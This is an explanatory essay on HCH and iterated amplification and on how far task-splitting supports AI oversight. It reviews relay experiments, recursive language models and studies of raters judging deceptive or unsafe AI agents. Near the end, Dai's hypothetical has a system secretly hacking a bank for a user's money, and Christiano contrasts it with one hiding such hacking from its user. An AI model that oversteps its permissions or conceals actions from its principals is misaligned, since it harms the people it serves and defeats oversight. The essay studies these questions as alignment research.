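In this proposal, a planner model with more than human ability would learn to divide a hard task into parts. A second AI of roughly human ability solves each part and scores the solution. The planner then combines the solutions, and a rules-based program called a verifier checks whether the complete result is correct. The planner learns from the sum of the verifier's score and the scores for the parts. Before this stage, people train the human-level AI on tasks they can judge themselves, and they keep updating it as their values change. On the hard tasks, this AI judges the parts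 in their place.

Under the scheme, Hugh doesn't have to split the problem himself, but somebody still has to check whether good parts make a good whole. Mai and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The parts are asking a person which restaurants they like, finding one that suits everybody, and booking a table. A sensible program asks everyone, finds the overlap and books once. A bad program uses the same parts in a different order, booking a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and then looking for the overlap. A judge who saw only the parts would approve each one, and a verifier that checked only whether the group had a table at a suitable restaurant could pass both programs.

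Mai and colleagues call the assumption that good parts make a good whole "part-to-complete generalization". They expect it to hold to some extent, and they propose to measure it by having non-experts judge parts of tasks that experts can judge as wholes. They also suggest restricting how the planner may combine the parts. For example, a ban on loops inside loops would have ruled out the bad booking program. But such a restriction works only if someone has foreseen the kind of mistake it should prevent.

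They also suggest not making the parts too simple, because the simpler the parts are, the more of the difficult logic the planner has to put into combining them. The same is true when Hugh does the splitting. If he gives each copy something trivial, the copies will make fewer mistakes, but he has to do more of the thinking himself when he chooses the questions and combines the answers.

Mai and colleagues also propose that the planner summarise its complete solution for the human-level AI to judge, though they admit that this judgement would be imperfect. The summary of a transit plan could leave out housing, as Hugh did, and a judge who had never thought about housing would not notice the omission. The proposal also needs a verifier to check whether the complete solution is correct. Code can be tested, but the planner would have no such check to learn from when choosing a transit system.

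In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler arrangement with real people. They gave human raters 3,957 questions from eight sets, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. In one form of help, Gemini divided each question into subtasks and answered those it was confident about. The raters could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. Gemini could then split any unresolved subtasks further or combine the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

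Majority-style votes among three raters were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions without help and 64.5 per cent with this help. The raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on the questions Gemini got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on those it got wrong. When they saw the subtasks, raters more often shared Gemini's mistakes, which are the ones a human supervisor most needs to catch. They also recognised 84.9 per cent of the unsafe plans, down from 89.7 per cent without help.

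Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the differences between conditions. The raters also often had little splitting or answering left to do. In the set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work, and a rater can correct a wrong answer much more easily than notice a missing subtask. The result is therefore a poor test of how well people answer subquestions, but a realistic warning about what may happen when a model chooses the parts and proposes the answers.

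### Where splitting begins to fail

An engineer who shares Wentworth's doubts worked on hardware that combined lasers, programmable chips and software, the kind of project that people start to split badly. The obvious split gives each of these to a different specialist, but he found that the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and that a chip problem could disappear once someone realised that the users needed something slightly different from what the team had assumed. In his experience, ten people can design such a device together, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others are doing.

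If Hugh sent the laser problem to a copy as a question about lasers, the copy would probably suggest a better laser or report that no laser was good enough. Either answer could be correct. To ask about the algorithm, Hugh would already need to suspect that the solution involved it, and that suspicion would come from knowing a fair amount about both lasers and the algorithm.

Dividing a task is hard when the right split depends on facts that come out only during the work, and when the finished answer doesn't show that a part is missing. Long multiplication has neither problem, however many digits the numbers have. A proof may need several attempts at a split, but Hugh can tell when an attempt has failed. The web projects and the laser device were harder to divide, even though each was small enough for a team of ten or fewer. Such a team can change the split as its members learn. HCH can match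 the team only if Hugh can tell, from short replies about the parts he chose at the start, that he chose the wrong ones.

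## Pieces that need more than one copy's time

The engineers who built the laser device could keep explaining things to each other throughout the project, but a copy of Hugh has at most a day. Some pieces take longer than that to understand, even when Hugh has chosen them well, so the copies have to share the understanding somehow.

### Learning algebra by evening

Christiano challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that the scheme could not pass. Yudkowsky described clever copies who know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the end of the day, when they stop. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses how the slope of the error changes as the network's weights change. The method does this without writing out the full table of those changes (the Hessian), which would have a trillion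 entries for a million weights.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, which he admits is slightly obsolete, because nothing in everyday life resembles it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no picture that would explain the method well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to use it in a design. Even if such a picture existed, he thinks that person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

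He thinks the copies will either never succeed or together carry out a program that does the mathematics while each of them shuffles symbols by rule. He compares the copies in the second case to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Hubinger's proofs show that copies can do this in principle, but it makes no use of Hugh's judgement, which is the reason for using him. A copy that doesn't understand the method can't tell whether the system is using it for good or ill. Letting the copy change a symbol now and then would not help, because it would not know which symbol to change.

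According to Yudkowsky, Christiano described the tree in a similar way, as people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole. Turns were limited to one day because the training method needs many examples of a person's complete turn, and month-long turns would yield too few. Yudkowsky grants that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would have less of this difficulty.

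### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that one obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment". Developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he didn't mean testing the Hessian-free case, but he thought the scheme could do things that looked even harder to him.

In the discussion under the post, he said he thought people had a good chance of learning, with moderate training, to break up such a task without acting as "human transistors". He expected good demonstrations within one or two years, but not a complete demonstration for hard tasks. One possibility was to leave parts of the reasoning as stubs, have ordinary people stand in for the missing copies, and work out in full any stub that a critic challenged.

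Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. They had not, and Christiano said that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. That progress was on physics questions that he considered easier than Hessian-free optimization. Yudkowsky's challenge therefore still lacked the test that was supposed to answer it, though the missed forecast does not show that the task is impossible.

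One commenter doubted that the scheme could safely replace a year of first-rate scientific thinking. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could not match one scientist with a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but was sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. He or she reasoned that someone with a week might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and still have time to add to it, but someone with half an hour would not. Another commenter thought that even a week might be too short for creative science or engineering, because each scientist could spend it absorbing the earlier work and run out of time before making any progress.

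Christiano's answer was that no single copy has to understand everything. If a theory says that reality is the one thing that satisfies both constraint A and constraint B, one copy can be responsible for A and another for B. Similarly, when drawing up a train timetable, one copy could know the rules on drivers' hours and another the capacity of the track. A third could send each of them a draft and ask whether it passes, without learning either subject.

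Christiano claimed that people can distribute anything they can formalize, including calculus. On this view, intuition only lets people reach quickly what they could reach slowly by following formal rules, and an ideal tree has plenty of time. This reply is strong when the copies have to check something but weaker when they have to invent something, because the rules of calculus determine which steps are valid but give little help in choosing a useful one. Christiano suggested that the tree could replace a flash of insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, and he agreed that everything would then depend on whether the copies could evaluate those solutions securely. He also acknowledged that copies who handle a theory purely by its formal rules may be unable to tell whether it is doing something harmful, which is Yudkowsky's second outcome.

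### The cost of catching up

An example with invented figures shows why the length of a turn matters so much. If each copy has eight hours, the first works for all eight and leaves notes that take half an hour to read. Every later copy reads all the notes so far, works for the rest of its time and adds another half hour of reading. The second copy therefore works for seven and a half hours, the third for seven, and so on. The seventeenth receives eight hours of notes and has no time left to work. The first sixteen copies do 68 hours of work out of a possible 128, and any later copies add nothing.

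For a time budget of T hours and r extra hours of reading per handover, with T a multiple of r, the total work before the chain stops is

T²/2r + T/2.

The first term grows with the square of the time budget. The commenter distinguishes between a week and half an hour. With the same half-hour notes, copies who each had a 40-hour week would do 1,620 hours of work before they got stuck. Copies who each had half an hour would do only half an hour of work in total, because the second copy would spend its whole turn reading.

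The model probably overstates the length of the later copies' notes, since those copies do less work. If the notes instead grow in proportion to the work, at half an hour of reading for every eight hours, each copy still has some time for new work, but the total never exceeds 128 hours.

Shortening the notes can keep the chain going. Suppose one copy spends six hours reading notes and its other two hours cutting them down to two hours of reading. The next eight copies can do 34 hours of work in total before the notes reach six hours again and another copy has to shorten them. This can repeat forever if two hours of notes can always hold everything later copies will need. If the shortened notes have to be ten minutes longer each time, reading them will fill a copy's whole day after 36 rounds. A copy may also cut something that turns out to matter, and later copies may never know it is missing.

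Dividing the notes avoids that risk because nobody has to throw anything away. The sixteen sets of notes could go into separate files, with an index that takes two minutes per file to read. A copy whose step depends on two of the files reads for about an hour and a half and works for nearly six and a half. When the index gets too long, the copies can divide that too, much as Ought's pointers let Hugh open a book a little at a time. But a step that depends on how all sixteen files fit together still requires eight hours of reading.

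### Ten minutes each

Ought tried an extreme version of this with real people. From September to November 2018, it had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that people solve by writing code. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer.

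The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. Ought expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem like these. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so if the format hadn't hindered them, one would expect them to have solved far more than four. But the time was unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. Ought didn't run a controlled comparison, and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone.

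Players solved a problem called Prize Strings by quickly building on each other's work. On another problem, 13 attempts came within a hundred-millionth of the correct value. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers without solving it. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code failed to record that a number's first digit had been used, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have needed to understand both the problem and a large program within ten minutes.

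One participant remembered opening some problems to find a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job that did not require understanding the rest. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime.

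Players also began to manage the notes without being asked. They labelled their contributions, crossed out dead ends and sometimes spent a whole turn tidying up. A reader later suggested having one player in every few only organize the notes, like the copy that writes the digests in the model above, but nobody seems to have tested this in the relay.

The project's leader thought the trial settled little, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results. The players were also strangers, and most had little practice, while copies of one person would know how that person writes notes. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best that a trained Hugh could do. Still, these problems take one person about an hour, and some of the documents had already become too long for a single turn. Ought's later experiments used a tree of separate subquestions instead,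 so nobody had to read a history of the whole problem.

### Four variables at once

A copy with time to read everything may still be unable to consider it all at once. Halford, Baker and colleagues measured this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed people graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, cheap fares might attract more passengers only if trains run often, and that might be true in the suburbs but not in the centre. The researchers chose this kind of problem because nobody can understand such a pattern by looking at fares, frequency and location one at a time.

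People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The study concluded that people can process about four related variables at most. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of working memory research, gives a similar limit of three to five meaningful items for the central store in young adults.

The tree's results depend partly on what people do when a task exceeds the limit. In an account of the study from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford says that a worker with too many variables to consider may be unable to proceed, which is at least obvious. He considers it more serious when the worker falls back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, and so makes the wrong decision. He says this problem is particularly acute under time pressure. A copy that simplified a transit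 plan this way would confidently return an answer to an easier question than the one it was given.

Paper and familiarity both ease the limit. Someone who knows a procedure for a five-way interaction can work through it on paper one line at a time, as with long multiplication, which supports Christiano's point about formal knowledge. Familiarity helps because working memory holds *meaningful* items. A mathematician can treat "the second derivative" as one item, while someone who learned algebra this afternoon has to keep track of several. But people usually build up such units through practice, which a copy cannot pass on in a note. A newcomer with excellent notes on calculus may therefore run out of working memory on a step that a mathematician would find easy.

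### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, tested what happens when nobody sees a whole text. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. The model could read only about 1,500 words at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage and then summarized batches of those summaries, repeating this until one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level as context.

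For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them out of seven. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15 per cent scored five. Some human-written summaries got the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

Some of the errors came directly from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir introduced a woman called Laura, who had aggressive breast cancer, without indicating why she was in the book. Someone with the whole book could quickly correct either mistake.

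Wu and colleagues also describe a loss that better summarizing might not repair. A novel can build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in its chapter's summary. Nobody working from the summaries can then recover the theme, although it may be what the book is about. Similarly, the summary of a mystery's early chapter may omit a detail that becomes important only 200 pages later. In the handover model, the equivalent is a digest that leaves out something a later copy will need.

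The scores are outdated, since GPT-3 was weak by current standards and later models can take in a whole novel at once. But the missing theme does not depend on the model's weakness, because a careful human who summarized one chapter without seeing the others could drop the same details for the same good reason.

### Models that call themselves

Later systems divide the text instead of compressing it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input outside the model. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and to call further models on the slices it chooses. This is close to HCH with pointers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design that is even closer to Hugh's position, because each call receives only the text for its own subproblem and returns only the answer.

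Dividing a task works very well when only a few facts matter. One test gave GPT-5 questions about 1,000 documents, each answerable from only a few of them. The documents totalled between 6 and 11 million tokens (word fragments), far more than the model could read directly. A system that repeatedly summarized what it had read got 70.5 per cent right, and the recursive version with one level of calls got 91.3 per cent. A smaller model did the summarizing to save money, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

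Two other tests were shorter but denser. OOLONG requires the model to label nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. Zhang and colleagues gave both to GPT-5 and to an open model, Qwen3-Coder, with these scores out of 100:

| | GPT-5: entries | GPT-5: pairs | Qwen3-Coder: entries | Qwen3-Coder: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
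| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 scored almost zero on the pairs test, even though the whole test was only 32,000 tokens long and fit in its context. Dividing the work improved the score enormously, and deeper trees improved it further. This is a serious counterexample to the view that workers who each see only a small part of the material can't handle it when its parts depend on each other.

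The counterexample is a special case, though. Each pair involves two entries, a few lines of code are enough to combine them, and no call has to learn anything that takes long. The result supports Christiano's claim about formal knowledge, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody can write down how the parts relate.

Qwen3-Coder did worse on both tests with two or three levels than with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which deeper calls passed on. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) found a similar decline in two other open models. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 100 per cent alone to 85 with one level of calls and 70 with two, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 per cent alone to 60 with one level and 55 with two.

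In one of its failures, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a text. With two levels of calls, it lost track of the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28 and so on), a sensible answer if the question is read out of context.

Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 per cent on OOLONG with one level of calls is also misleading because, according to Wang's notes, the model alone had found the answers but lost every mark for writing them in the wrong format. Together with the GPT-5 results, these trials suggest that extra depth helps only when the individual worker is already reliable.

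An older project by Ought shows how splitting a task can help before a worker reaches its limit. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) split up questions about scientific papers, for example by having a model find the relevant section before it answered. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38 to 69 per cent. They say the splits helped mostly by letting the model use long texts better. But human developers designed the splits and had access to the correct answers while improving them.

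### People with a few of the pieces

Most of these experiments put a model in the copy's place. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave some of the pieces to people. GPT-5-mini divided each of 191 questions it was unsure about into about nine subtasks and answered them. People recruited online then answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80 per cent, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

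Compared with that of people who answered whole questions without help, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on factual questions that needed a web search, 18 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and 25 points higher on questions about long passages of text. It was the same on three sets of questions about deception and 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

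The deception result shows most clearly that a piece can lose information needed for the overall task. In one kind of example, the task was to judge whether an AI giving somebody gardening advice was behaving suspiciously. The model split the conversation into subtasks about gardening. People could answer all of them correctly and learn nothing about the AI's behaviour, because judging it depends on how the whole conversation fits together. A better list of subtasks would have included the question about deception, but whoever answered it would have needed to read the whole conversation.

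The gains are less clear than they look. On the long passages, where accuracy rose most, the model passed only 0.5 per cent of the subtasks to people, who therefore contributed almost nothing. On the web-search questions, people received nearly half of the subtasks, and accuracy rose by 10 points. The samples were also small. For example, only about 15 of the 191 questions came from GPQA Diamond, and Xu and colleagues point out that the participants were not experts, which matters a great deal on that set. The experiment gives good reason to worry about splits that lose the point of a question, but it is weak evidence about what trained people could do with good splits.

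### From ten minutes to a day

People read much more slowly than these models. The OOLONG list in the table was 131,000 tokens long, or roughly 98,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about six and a half hours of an eight-hour budget to read it once. A worker with 15 minutes could read fewer than 4,000 words and would have no time to think about them. Catching up is therefore a minor problem for a model but would be a serious one for a copy of Hugh.

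However, Hugh can learn during his day. He can notice that a question makes no sense, look up an unfamiliar term, and ask what "hand" means in the sentence he has received. A person who saw the request for magic numbers would probably ask to see the text again. Some mistakes that models make with isolated pieces should therefore be rarer in a tree of careful people, as long as the wording looks odd enough to question and the copies have time to ask.

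When this failure begins depends on how much a copy must understand at once to do a single step, and how long that takes to learn. The size of the whole task is a poor guide. Recursive models answered questions over 11 million tokens when each answer depended on a few documents, while GPT-5 on its own failed at 32,000 tokens when it had to relate everything to everything else. In the relay, strangers working ten minutes each already struggled with puzzles that take one person about an hour, though that test is too rough to set a threshold. If each copy has a day, the failure should begin at the first idea that Hugh needs more than a day to learn and can't write down as a procedure or divide among copies who each know a part.

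Which subject first needs more than one copy's time depends on what Hugh already knows. For Yudkowsky's copies, who start with arithmetic, it may be calculus. A Hugh with a mathematics degree could start on Hessian-free optimization in the morning, but he would have the same trouble with the first subject he needed and had never studied.

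## How small a piece can be before skill is lost

One remedy for a subject that takes more than a day to learn is to cut it into smaller pieces. Christiano also wants small pieces because a copy who reads a few words is harder to corrupt than one who reads all day. But people do many things well only when they can see the whole task, and they lose that skill when they see only a piece. The pieces therefore need to be small enough to be safe but large enough for Hugh to be useful.

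In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One obstacle he listed was that some parts of human thought may be "too big to safely learn from a human, yet can't be safely decomposed". He split the money between three entries, all about the size of the pieces.

### Questions that could turn a copy

Christiano uses "attack" to mean any message that makes a person stop behaving cooperatively, whether or not anyone intended it to. For instance, a message might blackmail Hugh or persuade him with a clever argument to sabotage the work. Asking ten copies instead of one doesn't help, because all ten react the same way. A copy who has turned against the project can also write replies that turn other copies against it when they read them.

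Christiano hopes to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, a goal he calls security amplification. Suppose every question has a complexity, k. Hugh can split a question into simpler ones until he reaches questions too simple to split, at a complexity Christiano calls k⁰. Christiano hopes that k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one person.

If kᴬ is higher than k⁰, nobody in the group ever has to read an attack. The copies break a question as complex as kᴬ into pieces below kᴬ, which are safe because no attack is that simple. An attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Christiano would repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until an attack would have to be too complex for anyone to produce. If kᴬ is lower than k⁰, the plan fails, because a question that nobody can split any further may itself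 be an attack.

### Measuring how simple a question is

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking someone to pick questions at random by any method that isn't malicious. The person might sometimes type random letters, sometimes ask about an event in their own life, and sometimes sort all possible questions into categories and toss a coin at each fork. Half the time, they think of a random question, imagine answering it, and pick one of the subquestions that come up along the way. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, its complexity is

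k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit means a question is half as likely to turn up. A question that turns up once in about a million picks has a complexity of 20 bits. Complexity depends on rarity rather than length, so a long question that people often ask can be less complex than a short string of odd words.

A subquestion tends to be simple if it could have come from many different parents. "When did the strike happen?" might come up while someone is working out whether the strike helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. Each parent gives the random process another way of reaching the subquestion. If every parent has N subquestions, then

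µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where Q′ is the subquestion and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are its possible parents. The 2 is there because the process looks for subquestions only half the time, and the N because it then has to pick this one out of N.

Suppose Hugh splits each question into 16 subquestions, so that 2N is 32. If a subquestion has 64 parents of 40 bits each, their probabilities add up to 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁴. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has at most 39 bits and is simpler than its parents. With only 16 parents, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 41 bits, which doesn't guarantee that the subquestion is simpler. It could still be simpler, because the process may reach it in other ways.

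The break-even point is 32 possible parents for each piece. To be sure of making progress, Hugh has to discard more than five bits of information about the parent question each time he splits it, so that anyone who sees the piece has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent.

That is the opposite of what Hugh needed when he was choosing a transit system. "How many people travel from the harbour to the centre each day?" could belong to hundreds of projects, so it is simple by this measure. But it is also the kind of request without context that led the copies to miss housing. If Hugh says what the number is for, a copy can guess the parent task, and the bound no longer shows that the piece is simpler than its parent.

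Christiano called his definition provisional and was sure it was not the right one. He thought a better analysis would need a way of splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions has a much larger set of possible parent questions. Even with a perfect definition, he would still have to prove other things, including that every question above k⁰ splits into simpler ones and that a group behaves well whenever all its members do.

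### Between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ questions

Under this definition, the simplest attack is the one that random picking would find soonest, so people can look for it. Christiano has in mind an attack on a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone has thought of. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produce about two million in a year. He suspects that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people picking at random, which would make a year's work by those ten worth between 20 million and two billion random questions.

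Christiano would be surprised if a search on that scale found an attack on a careful person, and if it did, he thinks the person could probably learn to resist it. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure where in between the attacks would begin. Both figures are intuitions rather than results of an actual search.

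William Saunders translated the figures into more familiar units in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), treating each as the number of different messages that a copy might see:

| Kind of message | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
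| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical text allows more words because a reader can partly predict each word from the ones before it.

If every subquestion has 64 parents, the bound falls by one bit per level, so reducing a 100-bit question to 27 bits takes 73 levels of splitting. With 1,024 parents, the bound falls by five bits per level, and 15 levels are enough. Distillation makes a deep tree practical to compute, but Hugh still has to find splits that discard enough information at every level.

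It is hard to say how short an attack could be. In 2022, a philosophy student defending HCH pointed out that political manifestos have persuaded some readers to abandon their previous goals. The student doubted that six ordinary words could do that to a careful researcher, but would not rule it out for a message of 280 characters. That is roughly 50 words, more than Saunders's upper figure. A critic replied that the opening message only has to make the reader ask a question whose answer continues the argument.

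### High and low bandwidth

Saunders uses these numbers to distinguish two versions of the scheme that people often confuse. In the high-bandwidth version, a copy has between 15 minutes and a day and may read whatever it can in that time. In the low-bandwidth version, both the question a copy sees and the replies it reads from other copies must come from a fixed, finite set of messages. A copy can still pass along longer material without reading it.

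Most discussions of HCH, including the arguments about transit planning and Hessian-free optimization, assume high bandwidth. Saunders came to believe that Christiano's approach depends on low bandwidth, because with high bandwidth a single corrupted copy could corrupt others, and a bigger tree has more copies who might be the first to be corrupted. He warns readers who find the high-bandwidth version plausible against counting Christiano's confidence as further support, since that confidence is mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Working this out made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

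Meta-execution, Christiano's procedure for working at low bandwidth, represents anything long as a tree of short messages connected by pointers. For example, a copy might see only "a request [1] with a condition [2]" and have to decide which pointer to open. Together, the copies can answer a question even though none of them reads anything as complex as the question itself.

If the set of possible messages is finite, somebody could in principle show Hugh every one of them and record his responses in a lookup table. The tree would work just as well with the table in his place. So, as Saunders says, anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task, however many times the tree consults it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree of people could. At 30 seconds a message, recording 10⁸ responses would take about 400 people a year, and recording 10³⁰ would be impossible.

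If one table entry is to replace one decision, the limit must cover everything a copy sees during its turn, which makes it tighter than it looks. A copy that asks 16 subquestions sees 17 messages: the question it was given and 16 replies. If these share 27 bits equally, each message gets about 1.6 bits, enough to distinguish three possibilities. With 100 bits, each message could be one of about 60. In practice, Hugh would have to ask fewer questions or leave most of the replies unopened.

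### Translating without seeing the sentence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and critic of the scheme, gave translation as an example of a skill that would be lost if the work were split into small pieces. A bilingual person learns to translate new phrases from seeing many others alongside their translations, but may be able to use that knowledge only by looking at a phrase and translating it. A person who can't explain how they do this can't divide the work among copies of themselves.

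The French sentence "Il lui a posé un lapin" literally means that he put a rabbit to her, but as an idiom it means that he stood her up. A copy who sees only the last word will correctly answer "rabbit". The tree could still translate the sentence correctly with a good dictionary, which would list the idiom. A dictionary would help less with a sentence that is faintly sarcastic, or too formal for the person speaking, because a translator chooses the English for such a sentence by ear.

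Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks, though he expected the translations to get worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. In effect, the scheme would replace Hugh with what Christiano called an impoverished overseer, who can respond to only the billion most common questions. A billion possible questions corresponds to about 30 bits, or about 11 words of ordinary English.

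He then asked whether enough copies of this impoverished Hugh, suitably arranged, could still reach any level of ability, a property he calls universality. The copies could not solve every problem Hugh can, since they would lack his French. But they might find out what they need, for example by learning to use dictionaries and translators, and become as able as any other system in the long run.

If the impoverished Hugh is universal, then his answers to those simple questions are a complete core for reasoning, meaning that consulting the table often enough could produce thinking of any sophistication. Christiano notes that if people are universal, some core must exist, because the answers to every question a person could put into words in a lifetime would form one. Finding a small core is much harder. He thought that if amplification works, there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would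 use a core that researchers understand, and otherwise a messy one learned from people.

Hubinger's copies can run any program that someone has already written. To be universal in this sense, the core would also have to lead the copies to good methods that nobody gave them.

### Knowing what the user meant

Dai considered translation a relatively harmless case. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he argues that the abilities that are supposed to make the tree safe would be lost in the same way. To split a request well, Hugh has to understand what the user meant and know how to get it done. He also has to be corrigible, which here means trying to help while keeping the user informed and in control. When Dai examined how he does this himself, he found that he builds a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and balances the request's wording against the user's values.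 He could not explain most of these steps well enough for someone else to follow them.

If Hugh can apply his knowledge only to a whole request from a person he can picture, then he can't use it once the request is split up, and he will take everything literally. He may not even notice a problem, because seeing that a sentence has two meanings requires a good grasp of the language. In Dai's example, a user asks for some money, and the system secretly hacks into a bank without realising that the user would object.

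Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would avoid. He would reserve "incorrigible" for cases such as a system hiding the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. He thinks a small core could reliably avoid that kind of deliberate misbehaviour and become better at understanding people as the tree grows. But he agreed that it could not reliably detect ambiguities or errors. A tree with such a core might have good intentions and still be bad at any job that depends on what somebody meant.

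The discussion itself provided an example. Christiano had warned that Hugh could do harm by asking "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both Saunders and Dai misunderstood the warning, and Dai guessed that over 80 per cent of readers were confused too. Christiano explained that the second question treats a guess about the user's values as if it were certain. It would be better to ask what to do given a best guess about those values, because the answer might be to check with the user. Saunders and Dai knew the subject well and could see the whole paragraph, yet they needed several messages to sort this out. A copy who could see only ten words would have had a much worse chance of understanding the warning.

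### Getting the skill from somewhere else

Christiano's main answer is that the impoverished Hugh can draw on people who have the skill. The system could study texts and recordings, question translators, and store what it learns in a form that need not fit into any one copy's view. Dai objects that this only moves the problem to the translators. If the system shows them large pieces, a bad message could corrupt them, and the system would then learn from corrupted people. If it shows them small pieces, it doesn't learn what they know. He also asks why anyone would build a tree of literal-minded copies when ordinary machine learning could learn from the same sources.

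During the prize discussion, Dai concluded that, depending on the size of the pieces, the scheme could be aligned or as capable as the best AI, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only certain techniques, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In his view, any source of knowledge that might be dangerous, including human experts, is a separate problem to solve. That is a reasonable limit for a research project, but it leaves open how the tree would safely get the expert knowledge a city needs for good translations or a good transit plan.

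As with the manual, Saunders hoped that researchers could do the hard thinking beforehand and train a person and a group of assistants to notice ambiguities. Dai replied that if the training amounts to following exact rules on tiny messages, one might as well run the rules on a computer. Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the tree. First, the rules might describe a method that is far too slow to run directly, and amplification could train a fast approximation of it. Second, people answering even very short questions can express much more than anyone could write out as code.

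Christiano's idea of replacing insight with search might also help the tree rediscover a skill. Searching every possibility would take far too long, so he pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches a small part of the possible moves, trains a network to predict the result of that search, and then uses the network to search further. Amplification could do the same for other problems, and the network could learn heuristics without copying Hugh's.

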